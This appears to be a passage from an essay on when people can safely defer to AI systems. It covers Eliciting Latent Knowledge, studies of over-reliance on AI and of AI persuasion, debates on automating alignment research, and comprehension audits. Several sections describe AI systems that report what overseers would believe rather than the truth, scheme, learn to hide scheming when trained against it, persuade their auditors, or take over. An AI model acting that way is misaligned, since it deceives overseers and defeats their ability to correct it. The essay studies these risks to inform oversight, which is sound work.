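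A person who approves or rejects answers is like that fixed opponent. Self-play partly avoids the problem because the opponent improves along with the program, although it left KataGo with its blind spot for loops. But the people who judge a language model don't get better at spotting errors each time the model's errors become less obvious.

Developers also train language models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark, and on those tasks a model is more like an engine. Its judgement of whether a proof works therefore deserves more trust than its judgement of whether a research plan is promising, even if it sounds equally confident about both.

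### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why approval could be a poor guide even if people never made a mistake on the training questions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and can ask the system whether the diamond is still there. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have the information to detect this, because it has learned to predict in detail the results of each action in the vault. The problem is how to train it to report that information.

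The obvious method is to ask questions to which people already know the answers and reward correct replies. Two very different systems would do equally well:

- One translates what the system has worked out into an answer. If the diamond is gone, it replies that the diamond is gone.
- The other predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. If the picture would fool the person, it replies that the diamond is safe.

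Both give the same answer and get the same reward whenever the person can tell what happened. They differ only when the person can't tell, and the developers couldn't include those cases in training.

The 1960 game between Botvinnik and Tal offers a chess version. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about positions, rewarding it on those that grandmasters have settled, and someone then asks whether 25.Bf3 works. If the system reported an engine's findings, it would say no, because of the reply 25...Ra8. A system that predicted what grandmasters would conclude would have had a perfect record until then, but it would say yes, since every analyst had overlooked that reply.

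Mistakes in the training answers make this worse, because a system that predicts the experts' mistakes then earns more reward than one that reports the truth.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a solution by proposing training methods and trying to describe a case in which each would fail. They found such a case for every method they proposed. One idea was to penalise complicated systems, in the hope that honest translation is simpler than modelling a person. But an AI system might represent the world in concepts so unlike ours that translating them is harder than predicting what a person would say. Another was to have AI systems help people label harder cases. People could then check more cases, but not all of them.

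Their failure shows that a perfect score on checkable questions can't rule out the second kind of system, but not that ordinary training usually produces one, because they were looking for a method that would work in the worst case. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the difficulty with drug testing in cycling, where Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he had a very sophisticated way of hiding the drugs.

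This problem largely doesn't arise with engines, because anyone who doubts that a move wins can have the engine play the position out instead of relying on its report. An AI system that judges a research plan can't show that its verdict is right this way unless somebody carries out the plan.

### How people defer in practice

The philosophical accounts assume that people weigh the evidence before they defer. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested this assumption in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot, which they had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants scored 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident,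 even when it had misled them.

If people had checked the answers well, the wrong ones would have done little harm. But the experiment doesn't show that using the chatbot was foolish. Right answers raised scores by 25 points and wrong ones lowered them by 15, so the chatbot would raise the average score if it was right on more than 37.5 percent of the puzzles. A good chatbot is right far more often than that. Accepting its answers uncritically can therefore improve people's overall results while leaving them unable to catch the remaining errors.

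Doctors who use AI may also become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the centres introduced it, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards.

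A fall of six percentage points is large, though the data are compatible with a fall of about 2 to 10 points. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, that matters even when the software is available, because an expert who has stopped looking carefully is less able to catch its mistakes.

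Even people who consider the arguments may go wrong if the machine argues better than they can judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI arguing for it, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

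| Comparison | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI against ordinary people | 8.2 |
| AI against the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| AI against elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI against elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length, against coached debaters | 0.0 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but any improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. Speed and length mattered much more. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead disappeared.

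This makes the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence less useful. The AI was arguing for a position it was assigned, so its success had nothing to do with which side was right. A novice who sides with whoever has more facts and quicker answers will tend to side with the AI. Limiting its replies would help, as Kenton and colleagues found with a 150-word limit on their critic. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as coached debaters, who moved opinion by nearly ten points.

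These were members of the public discussing policy, and experts judging a question in their own field may be harder to sway. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Alex faced a milder version of this problem in Deception Chess, when he finished the game fairly confident that a liar was his honest adviser.

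### Handing over research on AI safety

The dispute over deference matters most for AI safety research. If AI progress is fast, people may have to rely on AI systems to do much of this research, including studies of whether later systems are trustworthy. A deceptive system would then have an unusually good opportunity to mislead people, and an honest but mistaken one could do nearly as much harm.

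Yudkowsky and Irving debated the subject at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, which means ensuring that AI systems far smarter than people are safe. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky gives his reasons for this view elsewhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that an AI system no smarter than people couldn't solve the problem, and that people couldn't trust a system smart enough to solve it until the problem was already solved. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, conclude in *The Problem* (2025) that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction.

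Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, disputes that the problem is circular. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on aligning the next one, so researchers don't need to align a superintelligence directly.

This is an easier target, but trusting a model more than oneself requires some evidence that the model deserves that trust. For experiments, the results could provide it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to help with conceptual questions, where a good answer is harder to recognise. He thinks there is a real chance of success but that failure is plausible at several points.

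In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that deferring to AI systems will go well only if they aren't scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them) and are good enough at the work that matters. That work includes messy and philosophical questions on which they get little or no feedback. An honest system could still fail the second condition, for example by being overconfident about a strategy that nobody can test for years.

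Deference can be partial. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* also describes handing over some tasks fully while people keep control of others. A laboratory might let AI systems write and run experiments but leave people to decide whether to release a model. But those people would base their decision on the experiments, so errors in the AI systems' work could still decide the outcome.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he is not confident in existing methods. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems, even in a simplified mathematical setting, and that the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. He also doubts that good behaviour now reliably predicts good behaviour later. In about 2022 his team at DeepMind trained a model that avoided racism when it answered factual questions. After they taught it to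 write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

His organisation, Resolution, plans to use AI systems heavily for theoretical research, partly because people can check proofs, which reduces how much they have to take on trust. But a proof can't establish whether the mathematical model describes real AI systems, just as Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

Much of the dispute is about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and still recover. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, an AI adviser builds up a record that people can learn from, as a chess engine does. Yudkowsky fears that there won't be time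 for repeated attempts, in which case the mistake that matters most will happen before anyone can learn from it.

Learning from mistakes also depends on what people do when they find one. If they see signs of scheming and train the system until the signs disappear, they may have removed the scheming or only taught the system to hide it. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* thinks hiding is more likely and that developers should stop at that point. Another commenter suggests studying when the behaviour does and doesn't occur. Developers would at least learn more from this than from a single test that the system passed after training.

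In November 2026 Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find the solution as they improve.

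Combining several approaches could work better than using any one alone, but a system that is good at deceiving people might defeat them all in the same way. People would also still need to recognise which approach had worked.

Christiano and Irving both want developers to slow down, and Bensinger and colleagues call for aggressive government action. So people who disagree about whether deference can eventually be safe still agree that developers are moving towards it too fast. On Irving's view, extra time would help because safer training methods might be several times slower than unsafe ones. On Greenblatt's view, it would help because researchers could test the systems before relying on them.

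### Comprehension audits

One way to limit deference is to require that people still understand the work they approve. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that the amount of AI-written work may overwhelm human oversight well before the work becomes too difficult for experts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

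Their proposal resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or software, sometimes at random and sometimes because there are signs that nobody reviewed it properly.
2. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice.
3. Those people explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
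4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the people responsible have put the problem right.

Nobody has to understand everything, but each important aspect must have had at least one person who understood it when the team approved the work. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing releases. A failure should not count against anyone's performance review, since that would give people more reason to hide what they don't know.

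A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of all contributions would fail and the auditors choose n at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25 percent, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. If f is 5 percent, 17 audits would find one only 58 percent of the time, and reaching 99 percent would take 90 audits. For rarer failures, auditors would have to rely more on warning signs than on random selection.

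The prospect of an audit might also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often when they received incentives and feedback, though the wrong answers still influenced them.

An audit tests whether people can explain the work, not whether their explanation is true. If an AI system gave the team a persuasive but false account of an experiment, they might repeat it fluently. Auditors who ask unexpected questions have a fair chance of exposing this, but a smaller chance if they prepared with a similar AI system. Bodkin and colleagues also don't expect anyone to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can. So an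 audit could confirm that researchers understand how they trained a machine judge without showing whether the judge reports what it has worked out or what they would like to hear.

Requiring understanding also means leaving out some judgements that are probably right. For example, chess engines judge that 26.a4 would have won for Botvinnik. An annotator could explain the ideas behind the move, but probably not why White wins in every line, so a strict rule would exclude a verdict that is very likely true. That omission would do little harm in a chess book, but a company racing its competitors would be under pressure to accept a partial explanation as good enough. This is why Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors and consequences that the company has agreed to in advance.
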